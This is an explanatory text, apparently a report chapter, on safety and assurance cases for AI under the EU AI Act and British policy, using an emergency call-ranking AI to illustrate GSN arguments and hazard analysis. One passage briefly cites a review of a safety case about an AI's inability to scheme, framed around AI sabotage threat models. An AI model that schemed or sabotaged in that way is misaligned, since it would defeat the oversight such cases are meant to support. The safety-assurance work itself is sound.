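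The manufacturer of a listed component can choose between three routes. In type examination, the notified body examines a representative specimen, and the manufacturer ensures that the rest of production matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing. In unit verification, the notified body examines each individual machine. For learned software, type examination looks simplest, but the approval covers only one version, and retraining can change behaviour that the notified body has already examined. Full quality assurance handles frequent updates better, but the assessor looks more at the company's procedures than at the behaviour of any one model.

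On all three routes, an assessor at the notified body has to judge whether a learned safety function is safe enough. Locherer and colleagues propose an argument about tolerable risk that would give the assessor something definite to examine. The manufacturer could include it in the technical documentation under current law.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. For Section B, which includes vehicles and civil aviation, they apply only through the product's own sectoral law. Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for these requirements exist,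 manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

From January 2027 a notified body must assess learned safety components, but the new AI requirements may not apply until August 2028, which could leave a gap of about eighteen months. The Machinery Regulation already contains a few relevant rules, such as one that a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. These rules do not specify how much test data is enough or what error rate is acceptable.

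### General duties and British plans for frontier AI

Many uses of AI are covered by neither kind of law. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business without exposing the public to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. It prescribes no particular document. But in a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which is easier if it wrote down its reasons beforehand than if it reconstructs them for the trial.

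Beyond such general duties, Britain's legal landscape for AI is "patchy and confused", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which describes many regulators with nobody to coordinate them. The committee also objects that AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find the risks or prevent the harm.

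Britain has no legislative framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the fifth of which is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The committee wants the government to close this gap and also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, currently depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to a model before release.

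Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so "safety-proof" is an unfortunate term if it means proof. A developer could reasonably be required to show that the risk is below some limit. But Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds, which is another of the committee's ten gaps, and Parliament would need to deal with this first. Without a threshold, each developer would choose its own top claim, and two safety cases that both concluded "acceptably safe" could mean very different things.

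The committee also found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's remarks set out principles for an international discussion and create no legal duty.

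### Should the law require assurance cases?

The best argument for requiring an assurance case is that the AI Act already expects providers to demonstrate compliance through documents, yet lets them leave out the reasoning. An official who receives hundreds of pages about the call ranker would have to work out why the provider thinks next winter's calls will resemble the recorded ones. If the provider had to state its reason, she could go straight to it and ask for the evidence.

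Requiring an assurance case would also make it harder to shift responsibility. A provider that has written "the AI meets the 1% limit on daytime calls in English" has committed itself to a claim and its conditions. The emergency service can see before signing the contract that the claim doesn't cover night calls, and if the claim turns out to be false, it is clear that the provider made it.

The objections to a mandate are mostly about cost and who would judge the cases. Annex III covers systems that sort job applications and grade exams as well as those that affect ambulances, and a full safety case for each would be expensive. The EU postponed the existing duties partly because the burden was heavier than it had expected. Notified bodies would need people who can find the flaws in an argument, and they are already short of methods for assessing learned software. A company that writes a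 case only because it must may produce the kind of empty document that Kelly warned about. A mandate would also impose a definite cost on companies for a benefit that researchers have hardly measured.

Opponents can also point to the old power-press regulations. Where regulators know which precautions work, an inspector can check compliance with a specific rule in minutes, whereas an argument takes much longer to assess and a clever author can make a weak one look convincing. This is a good reason to keep specific rules for things like logging and data retention. The reason is weaker for the accuracy of a learned component, because regulators do not yet know which steps reliably make one safe.

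Requiring an assurance case for every high-risk system would probably produce many cases that nobody outside the company reads. The requirement makes more sense where errors can kill and the law also specifies who reads the case. The NHS standards provide a reader without a notified body, because the manufacturer must give its safety case to an organisation that must then write its own. A similar rule in the AI Act would entitle the emergency service to the provider's argument and test results before the AI received its first call.

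## From an article of law to a claim that can be tested

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure for how many critical calls the AI may misrank. People set the 1% limit after reading the article, deciding what it means for emergency calls and choosing something to measure.

Software engineers often meet this problem. Kosenkov and colleagues reviewed research on regulatory compliance, and 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations, according to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026). The translation is easier to check if the author writes it as a chain of five premises:

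| Step | Premise for the call ranker |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 15 applies to the call ranker and requires an appropriate level of accuracy. |
| Interpretation | The accuracy is appropriate if the AI makes no more errors than dispatchers working without it. |
| Measurable property | The share of critical calls that the AI ranks as non-urgent measures its errors. |
| Threshold | The limit is 1%, because dispatchers working without the AI misjudge at least 1% of critical calls. |
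| Evidence | Tests show that the AI stays within the limit on the calls that the service will receive. |

Any of these premises could be false while the other four are true. Good test results would then not show that the call ranker complies with Article 15.

### The accuracy duty, step by step

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so a test before release covers only part of the duty. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The provider currently decides what accuracy is appropriate, but the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may one day narrow that choice.

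The comparison with unaided dispatchers is only one interpretation. A regulator might instead expect the AI to match the best comparable product, or to be as accurate as the provider can reasonably make it. Suppose a rival's system misranks 0.4% of critical calls, or 32 a year. A call ranker that misranks 80 a year would pass the comparison with dispatchers but fail the one with its rival. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

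The share of critical calls ranked as non-urgent is a poor measure of accuracy by itself. An AI that ranked all 400,000 calls as critical would score 0%, the best possible result, but its ranking would not help dispatchers prioritize calls. The provider therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, meaning non-critical calls that the AI ranks as critical. If the AI raised false alarms on just 5% of the 392,000 non-critical calls, dispatchers would have to handle 19,600 false alarms alongside the 8,000 critical calls.

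The word "critical" needs a definition too. Clinicians could listen to the recordings and decide which calls sounded critical, or the service could check hospital records for what was wrong with each patient. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 critical patients have calls that give no hint of danger. The AI ranks all 400 as non-urgent, along with 60 of the other 7,600. If clinicians define "critical" from the recordings, the AI misranks 0.8% of critical calls and meets the limit, but if the service uses hospital records, the same AI misranks almost 6%. Article 10 is relevant to this choice because it requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

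Even if a threshold is well founded, error rates can differ widely between groups of callers, because the threshold limits only the average. Suppose 500 of the 8,000 critical callers have a strong accent. If the AI misranks 40 of them and 40 of the other 7,500, its error rate is 8% for callers with a strong accent but 1% overall. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, when appropriate, give the system's performance for specific groups, so the provider may have to disclose the 8%. If the service considers that figure unacceptable, the assurance case needs a separate threshold for the group.

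The last step is to provide the evidence. Statistics can show how strongly the test results support the 1% claim, but they cannot correct a bad definition of "critical".

### Where to record the interpretation in GSN

A hurried author might put everything between the law and the test into one context element:

- G12 (goal): The call ranker achieves an appropriate level of accuracy.
  - C4 (context): "Appropriate" means that the AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.
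  - G3 (goal): The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.

The step from G3 to G12 now looks logically valid because C4 makes the two goals mean the same thing. The choices a critic might attack are all inside C4's definition, and GSN doesn't require support for a context. An assessor who follows the solid arrows would go straight from G12 to the test results and might never ask why 1% is appropriate.

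An assumption would be more candid, because it is openly unsupported. This works for a premise that everyone accepts, but here the claim of compliance depends on a premise that people could reasonably reject. A justification can give the author's reasons for choosing 1%, but it has no evidence beneath it and readers may treat it as a comment. It is safer to write the interpretation as goals:

- G12 (goal): The call ranker achieves an appropriate level of accuracy.
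  - C4 (context): AI Act, Article 15, as amended in July 2026
  - G13 (goal, undeveloped): An AI that ranks emergency calls is appropriately accurate if its error rates are no higher than those of dispatchers working without it.
  - G14 (goal, undeveloped): The errors that matter are critical calls ranked as non-urgent and non-critical calls ranked as critical.
  - G15 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatchers working without the AI misjudge at least 1% of critical calls.
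  - G3 (goal): The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.
  - G16 (goal, undeveloped): The AI ranks non-critical calls as critical no more often than dispatchers do.

Justification J1 from the original diagram has become G15, which needs evidence. G13 is partly a legal claim, so test data cannot support it. The author could cite a regulator's guidance, a lawyer's opinion or a decision by the emergency service, and an assessor could judge how strong each one is. If a court later rejected G13, the provider would know which part of the case had failed and that the evidence for G3 was still sound.

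Doing this for every word of a statute would make the diagram unreadable. A sensible rule is to write a premise as a goal if a competent critic might reject it and the conclusion would fail without it.

### What the published methods produce

Researchers have published several methods for translating the AI Act. These methods are good at dividing the Act into smaller parts, but they mostly leave the provider to set the threshold.

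*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. It sorts the duties under 11 headings, seven from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines and four for management and record-keeping. It then splits these into 48 sub-requirements and lists 66 activities for verifying them, drawn from standards, audit manuals and research papers. Its tables label 53 of the activities as controls, which check procedures and safeguards, and 13 as tests, which measure how the system behaves.

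The only activity the tables list for accuracy under Article 15 is checking the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a call ranker that was 70% confident about every call and right on 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated and still wrong on 30%. Another activity, listed under technical documentation, has the provider compile its performance results, again with no limit to compare them with.

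Buscemi and colleagues tried the breakdown on a system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. It helped them organise much material, including tests with simulated attacks and a rule that a person must check low-confidence detections. Under accuracy, they record that the performance metrics include confidence intervals and that engineers can adjust the thresholds at which the system's rules apply, but they do not state what share of attacks the system must detect.

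The Scania study also shows that the first step, classifying the system, can be open to challenge. Its results table lists the system as high-risk on the basis of critical infrastructure and safety components. But vehicles are Section B products, and Article 2 of the original Act, as reproduced by datenrecht.ch, exempts those from most of the duties. The system might still qualify as critical infrastructure, but the study does not explain why it would. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their breakdown as definitive and expect others to adapt it.

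Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, translates the articles into quality attributes, general properties such as robustness or traceability. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heidemann, Herd and colleagues, 2024) uses a list from *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Jessica Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024), which was based on an international standard. For Article 15, the attributes include functional correctness, fault tolerance and resistance to attack. Each attribute becomes the top goal of a GSN argument. "Functional correctness" is more useful to an engineer than "appropriate", but the provider still has to choose a measure and a limit.

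Another approach starts from standards that an industry already follows. *Leveraging Existing Road-Vehicle Standards to address EU AI Act Compliance* (Zafar, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compares the Act's high-risk requirements with standards such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. It finds both overlap and notable gaps, and works out an example assurance argument for one requirement. Heidemann and colleagues found that road-vehicle standards fit Article 9 on risk management well but are weaker on human oversight and transparency. A UN discussion paper, *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, proposes ISO 8800, which it dates to 2029, as a common framework for the industry. Less regulated fields such as education and finance have fewer standards to start from.

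In *Translating EU AI Act Transparency Requirements into Software Engineering Specifications*, Almentero, Sousa and colleagues (2026) go as far as setting thresholds. They extracted nine requirements from Article 13, on transparency, and matched each to quality characteristics from the same international standard. They then turned these into goals for an imaginary credit-scoring system, mapped the conflicts between the goals, and gave each goal a metric and a minimum score. For example, the system must disclose at least three factors behind each credit decision, and the guide to its outputs must score at least 60 on a readability test.

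The results show how easily meaning can change from one step to the next. One of the nine requirements is that the provider describe the system's accuracy, but its metric is how often the provider publishes performance updates, with a minimum of once a quarter. A provider could meet that minimum with four reports a year that leave out the accuracy figure. Another requirement is that the system identify itself as an AI to the deployer, which Article 13 does not require.

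Almentero and colleagues say their thresholds are illustrative and acknowledge that the extraction depends on the analyst's judgement. They did not check whether two analysts would produce the same list. They conclude that some provisions of Article 13 are technically indeterminate, because their meaning depends on where a company uses the system and how courts read the law. They do not identify these provisions, though the duty to make a system "sufficiently transparent" is an obvious candidate. They propose organisational governance alongside the technical specification, so that someone is responsible for decisions that cannot be reduced to a metric.

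### Claims across a supply chain

Suppose the provider of the call ranker buys its speech recognition from a supplier. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its own duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that uses a free and open-source speech recogniser may therefore have to gather all the evidence about it alone.

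Heidemann and colleagues propose a way to decide what such agreements should contain. They borrow from contract-based design, an engineering method that describes each component by its guarantees and the assumptions under which they hold. Their scheme has seven roles, from the data provider to the end user, and the guarantees become goals in GSN. In one example, a factory robot must stop when a person enters its work area. The developer of the person detector guarantees that its output is not biased with respect to any protected attribute. This guarantee assumes, among other things, that the training data represent the people the robot will encounter.

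Somebody then has to show that each assumption is true. In another of their examples, doctors use an AI to classify medical images for a device that reads brain signals. The developer guarantees heatmaps that correctly show which parts of an image influenced the classification, and assumes that the classifier reaches "the desired level of accuracy and robustness on training data". This assumption fairly limits what the developer has to show for the heatmap module, but it gives no figure for accuracy and covers only training data. The case therefore needs another contract covering accuracy on new patients.

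The call ranker's supplier might guarantee that its software gets no more than 5% of words wrong if callers speak English on a clear line. The supplier's assumption becomes a goal in the provider's part of the case. That goal is difficult to meet because people often call for an ambulance from roadsides and crowded rooms. Even on a clear line, the words the software gets wrong might include "not breathing", so the provider would do better to ask for a guarantee about the phrases that distinguish critical calls from others.

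According to SCSC, the two companies can record the match between guarantees and assumptions in a GSN contract module, and SACM has an equivalent.

If the emergency service substantially modified the ranker, it would become the provider under Article 25 and take over the provider's duties. The original company would normally have to give the service enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

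### Compliance and safety are different claims

The published methods mostly lead to claims of compliance, like G12, but the top goal of the original diagram, G1, is a claim about safety. Kosenkov and colleagues define regulatory compliance as a state in which a product's properties verifiably conform to the criteria in regulations. Safety depends on whether people come to harm. The two kinds of claim overlap because protecting health and safety is one of the Act's stated purposes, but either can be true without the other.

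A call ranker could meet the 1% limit and have every oversight feature that Article 14 lists, yet still be unsafe. Its dispatchers might understand its limitations, know the danger of relying on it too much and be able to override any ranking, but never reach the bottom of the list on busy nights. Misranked patients would then wait for an hour because nobody would catch the errors. The provider would still have enabled people to oversee the system, as Article 14 requires.

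The lawmakers evidently expected some compliant systems to be dangerous, because Article 82 lets the authorities demand action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a strict lawyer could argue that an unsafe system cannot be compliant. This is a good argument for risks that the provider knew about or could have foreseen, as it probably could have here, but Article 9 does not extend to unforeseeable risks.

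A ranker might misrank only 16 critical calls a year, in a control room where a second dispatcher reviews every low-ranked call within a minute. Suppose its provider deletes the automatic logs after three months, although Article 19 generally requires it to keep them for at least six. The provider has also left its address off the product and the documents. The system may be very safe, but its provider is breaking the law. Deleting the logs could hamper the investigation of a death, but it does not make the current rankings worse.

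The two claims should therefore have separate top goals. If the author placed compliance beneath G1, the missing address would undermine the claim that the ranker is safe. Placing safety beneath compliance would suit the strict reading of Article 9, but readers might then treat the legal conclusion as the purpose of the whole case. A single goal that the ranker is "safe and compliant" would be false for both systems, so readers could not tell from it which one endangers patients.

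Separate goals need not double the work, because GSN allows G3 and its evidence to support both, but the author has to check that the evidence fits both contexts. G1 concerns one control room, whereas the compliance claim, G12, covers the system's whole intended purpose, which may include services in other regions. A test on one city's calls might be enough for G1 but too narrow for G12.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

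In the diagram above, the engineer who writes G13 and G3 has in effect decided that 80 misranked critical calls a year are acceptable. One could reasonably object that an engineer should not settle this legal and political question, because the engineer has no public mandate and works for a company that may benefit from a looser limit.

Leaving the decision to standards bodies would only partly answer the objection. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, point out that industry-led organisations develop the standards that will put the Act into practice, and that precise standards are hard to write for a technology as new and complex as AI and for harms such as discrimination. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for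 the Act must put risks to individuals first.

The public may also find it hard to see how the standards bodies decide. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in November. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, but the citation does not settle how accurate a call ranker must be.

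A defender of the five-step method can answer that somebody always makes this choice. Every ranker in use has some error rate, and whoever releases it has accepted that rate, whether or not they wrote it down. Writing G13 as a goal gives critics a specific claim to dispute, but this helps only if someone outside the company can read it.

In *Safety in AI systems*, an article for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE suggest that regulators concentrate on the claims essential for safety. These are usually near the top of an assurance case. Rules about details lower down may not fit a particular argument and can add needless expense. Article 15 is at about the right level, but it sets no numerical limit. EU lawmakers could hardly set one figure for both exam grading and ambulance calls, but a national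 health ministry could set one for ambulance calls.

Adler and Kläs also describe a proposal from the ExamAI project that would leave developers less discretion. Developers would have to argue that they have reduced the risk as far as practicable, and also use figures to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. They could not stop at 1% if a cheap change would bring the rate to 0.5%. Somebody would still have to decide how much expense is practicable.

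For the call ranker, the emergency service should probably set the limit, because it has to answer to the public for the patients it reaches too late. The engineers' job is to tell the service the consequences of each limit. For example, an adjustment to the AI might halve the misranked critical calls to 40 a year but double the false alarms from 19,600 to 39,200. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many ambulances the service has and how long other patients can safely wait. The author can cite the service's signed decision, with its reasons, as evidence for G13, though a court could still find that the service had set the limit too high.

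## Hazard analysis and the claim that all hazards were found

The emergency service can set a limit on misranked calls only because someone has already recognised misranking as a danger. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such dangers. The results go into a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, possible consequences and the measures against it.

Strategy S1 in the call ranker's diagram argues over the identified hazards, so each hazard in the log needs a sub-goal stating that the service controls it. G3, for example, is there because the log lists "critical call ranked as non-urgent". A hazard missing from the log gets no goal and no evidence, yet the diagram looks just as complete without it. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore analysed the hazards before applying the AMLAS method.

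### Rating a hazard

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from ISO 26262. Engineers take a malfunction, such as a car that accelerates by itself, and imagine it in a particular driving situation. They rate the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how likely the car is to be in that situation) and the controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, which sets how rigorously the developer must reduce the risk. Below level A, ordinary quality management is enough.

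Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, give an example from industry. A car is slowing down at an intersection, at 40 km/h, when its motor produces unwanted drive force. Someone is crossing the road 33 metres ahead. The engineers gave the top ratings for severity and exposure but judged that the driver had a good chance of avoiding a collision, which resulted in level B. A language model's output matched their severity and exposure ratings but rated the driver as hardly able to intervene, which resulted in level D.

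The call ranker's rating would depend on controllability too. A misranked critical patient may die, and critical calls arrive about 22 times a day, so severity and exposure are both high. Goal G6 claims that dispatchers will catch nearly every error, but it still has no evidence about what dispatchers do. An analyst who assumes G6 is true can justify a less accurate AI, so until there is evidence, the analyst should assume that dispatchers catch few errors.

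### Looking for unsafe control actions

HARA starts from a malfunction, but patients can also come to harm when every part of a system works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, treats accidents as failures of control. It has four steps, which would go as follows for the call ranker:

1. The analysts name the losses to prevent, such as the death of a patient whom earlier help would have saved, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a critical call waiting unnoticed.
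2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Dispatchers send ambulances and can change rankings. The provider controls the AI through training, but learns about errors only if the service reports them.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. A dispatcher might fail to move a misranked call up, move up the wrong call, move the right one too late, or keep a call at the top after the crew has reached the patient.
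4. They look for reasons why this might happen. For example, the list may be longer than the screen, or months of good rankings may have taught the dispatcher to trust the AI.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a sepsis alert for premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators for storyboards. STPA's steps still worked, but the analysts had to allow for changes in an AI's role. The sepsis alert only advises doctors, yet it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The call ranker could control dispatchers in the same way if managers made them justify every override. The study did not compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so it does not show whether STPA finds more hazards.

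### Danger without a fault

ISO 21448, another standard for road vehicles, covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. It calls the circumstances that set off such behaviour "triggering conditions". For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a metal plate on the road for an obstacle and stop the car, and the vehicle behind might then hit that car.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard's procedure. Engineers identify dangerous behaviour, decide how much risk is acceptable, and search for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They change the design where necessary, then test known scenarios and look for unknown ones. In the standard's braking example, false braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human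 drivers. The comparison between the call ranker and unaided dispatchers is the same kind of benchmark.

A strong accent, a bad line, or a caller whispering because there is an intruder in the house could be a triggering condition for the call ranker, even when the software is running exactly as the provider trained it.

Identifying a triggering condition matters because a system that performs well in other conditions may not perform well in that one. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a learned detector that finds cars with laser sensors. They chose a cut-off for rejecting doubtful detections in one condition, such as clear weather, and kept it for another, such as rain. When they counted every sensor frame as a separate observation, the detector exceeded some error limits in rain and at long distance. But frames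 from the same drive are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that the detector met any limit.

### Four hazards of the call ranker

The three methods together could produce the following entries.

| Hazard | How it could harm a patient | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI ranks a critical call low. | The patient waits behind less urgent calls. | The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent. |
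| False alarms cause delays. | Dispatchers deal with false alarms while a critical caller waits. | In the busiest tenth of hours, the AI ranks no more than 5% of non-critical calls as critical. |
| The AI performs worse for callers with a strong accent. | Errors concentrate on a group that the overall average hides. | The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls from these callers as non-urgent. |
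| A dispatcher stops checking low-ranked calls. | Nobody catches the AI's errors. | The screen moves any low-ranked call that nobody has opened within three minutes to the top. |

The second requirement applies to the busiest hours because a false alarm does little damage when dispatchers are idle. The third limits the errors to five a year if 500 critical callers have a strong accent.

The last requirement covers only part of its hazard, since a tired dispatcher can open and close a call without noticing anything wrong. It also creates a new hazard, because on a busy night dozens of unopened calls could jump to the top at once and push a correctly ranked critical call down the list. The analysts therefore have to repeat the analysis after adding a requirement. They also need to verify that the finished system meets each requirement.

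### The argument by elimination

Many safety cases argue that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with every identified hazard. This argument holds only if they have identified all the hazards that matter. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group introduces GSN with an example of this argument, in which the strategy appeals to the "elimination of all hazards" under the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified".

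An assumption needs no support, so an author who copies the example can present detailed evidence about each known hazard but none that the list is complete. The call ranker's diagram makes completeness a goal, G2, so it needs support.

The word "credible" could also let an analyst make G2 true by dismissing every awkward hazard as far-fetched. The log should therefore include rejected hazards and the reasons for rejecting them, so that an assessor can disagree.

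Some cases do not address completeness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a case built on three threat models, all forms of sabotage by an AI, for not arguing that the list was complete.

The assumption may be reasonable for a power press, because the machine does one job in one place and decades of accidents have shown how it injures people. The call ranker works in a much more open environment, where callers can say anything. *ARGOS* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots that take spoken commands. Automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but people can ask for combinations that nobody put on the list.

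Learned behaviour makes the search harder still. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests using HAZOP or a similar process to find all the ways a learned component could contribute to a hazardous event. In HAZOP, analysts apply prompts such as "none", "more" and "late" to each function. For the call ranker, this quickly produces "ranks a critical call too low", but it doesn't reveal which callers the AI will misrank.

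If most critical calls in the training data came from panicked callers, and the AI learned to treat panic as a sign of urgency, it might give a low rank to a nurse who calmly reports a cardiac arrest. A hazard log is unlikely to include a caller's calmness, and a reviewer would not discover this hazard by reading the code. Retraining could also introduce new hazards of this kind after release.

There is some evidence that experts overlook common harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers listed for their own models, and 967 from researchers' frameworks, with 869 real incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups had paid little attention to. But the developers were mostly filling in a section of a model's description, and a proper hazard analysis might have done better.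 The incidents came from media reports, which favour certain kinds of harm.

### What evidence can support completeness?

One way to get evidence is to have a second team analyse the same system without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If both teams learned the same methods, both may miss the same hazards, such as the calm nurse, and the estimate will be too low.

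Incident records are useful because they don't depend on anyone's imagination. The service can check whether its log covers the causes of past delays, in its own control room and in others. But an AI may fail in ways that human dispatchers never did, and records from similar AI systems are hard to get. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that companies usually keep them private because of liability and intellectual property.

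Simulation can reveal some unknown hazards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates layouts with features such as clutter and narrow passages, then records those in which a simulated navigation system breaks its safety limits. The results become evidence in a GSN argument. Such a search can find only hazards that the simulator can represent.

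Field testing doesn't have this limitation. The AI could rank live calls for three months without showing dispatchers the results, while the service investigated every serious error. Suppose the trial covers 100,000 calls and finds no serious error whose cause is missing from the log. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, or 12 a year across 400,000 calls. The trial would also miss the hazard of dispatchers who stop checking, because they would never see the rankings.

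Longer trials would lower the 12 but would cost more. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing how much road testing carmakers need. Several looked promising, but all had gaps, and none could fully replace road testing.

No combination of this evidence can establish that the log contains every credible hazard. Siddique argues that nobody can verify this before deployment. It would be more honest to rewrite G2 as a claim about the remaining risk, which is also how ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios:

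- G2 (goal): The risk from hazards missing from the log is tolerable.
  - G17 (goal): Two teams searched for hazards independently and combined their results.
    - Sn3 (solution): Both teams' reports
  - G18 (goal): The log covers every relevant cause in the incident records of comparable services.
    - Sn4 (solution): Incident review
  - G19 (goal): No serious error in the trial on live calls had a cause missing from the log.
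    - Sn5 (solution): Trial report
  - G20 (goal, undeveloped): Any hazards that these searches missed add only a tolerable risk.

Only G20 remains unsupported. The service can make less depend on it by starting with one control room and keeping a second dispatcher on low-ranked calls. An assessor can then decide whether to accept the gap, which would have been easy to overlook if G20 had been stated as an assumption.

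### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model could provide a cheap additional hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) proposes using one to automate parts of STPA under human oversight, because few software teams have the time or safety experts to do the analysis themselves.

In the largest test so far, Wu and colleagues compared nine language models with certified engineers on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, 1,000 of which they kept for testing. The models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at explaining how the accident would unfold in the given situation, and they often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road.

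The models were also poor at rating risk. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common risk levels equal weight, compared with 0.171 for a few simple rules. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of hazards that they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. All the cases concerned unwanted drive force, so the results may not carry over to other hazards, and newer models may do better. The benchmark also measures agreement with the engineers, who may have been wrong.

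*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool designed to prevent omissions. For every control action in the diagram, the tool creates four slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots guarantee completeness only relative to the diagram, which the model also drafts. If the model leaves the night supervisor out of the diagram, the tool creates no slots for the supervisor's control actions.

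Using AI could make human analysts worse at finding hazards. Siddique argues that people who start from an AI's draft adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking what it found, and doubt themselves when they notice something it missed. Managers may also give them less time. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply, so if each cut an analyst's chance of finding a further hazard by a fifth, that chance would fall to about 41% of its original value. The model is theoretical, and no experiment has measured the four effects together in safety work. The human team should still finish its own list before it sees the AI's, because this precaution takes little extra effort.

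### Can the same methods find harms to fundamental rights?

A hazard log can also be incomplete because the analysts looked for only one kind of harm. Article 9 of the AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, whereas HARA rates severity by physical injury. If a caller's recording leaked to a newspaper, the harm would be serious, but HARA would rate its severity as zero.

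STPA adapts more easily, because a loss can be anything that people value. In the sepsis study, Rismani and colleagues listed the loss of patients' privacy alongside the death of a baby. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a tool that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The tool uses written rules rather than machine learning. The losses included wrongly denied benefits and the inability to contest a decision. In one scenario, the tool relies on outdated records, and a caseworker who trusts it too much approves the result.

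The eight participants came from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. They helped the researchers find hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal. But the study included neither benefit claimants nor the tool's developers, and one of the ombudsman's staff described the method as "a completely different way of thinking" from their own focus on people. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and Smart, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners, who saw value in the structure that safety methods provide, but it also identifies obstacles to using them in the fast-paced machine-learning industry.

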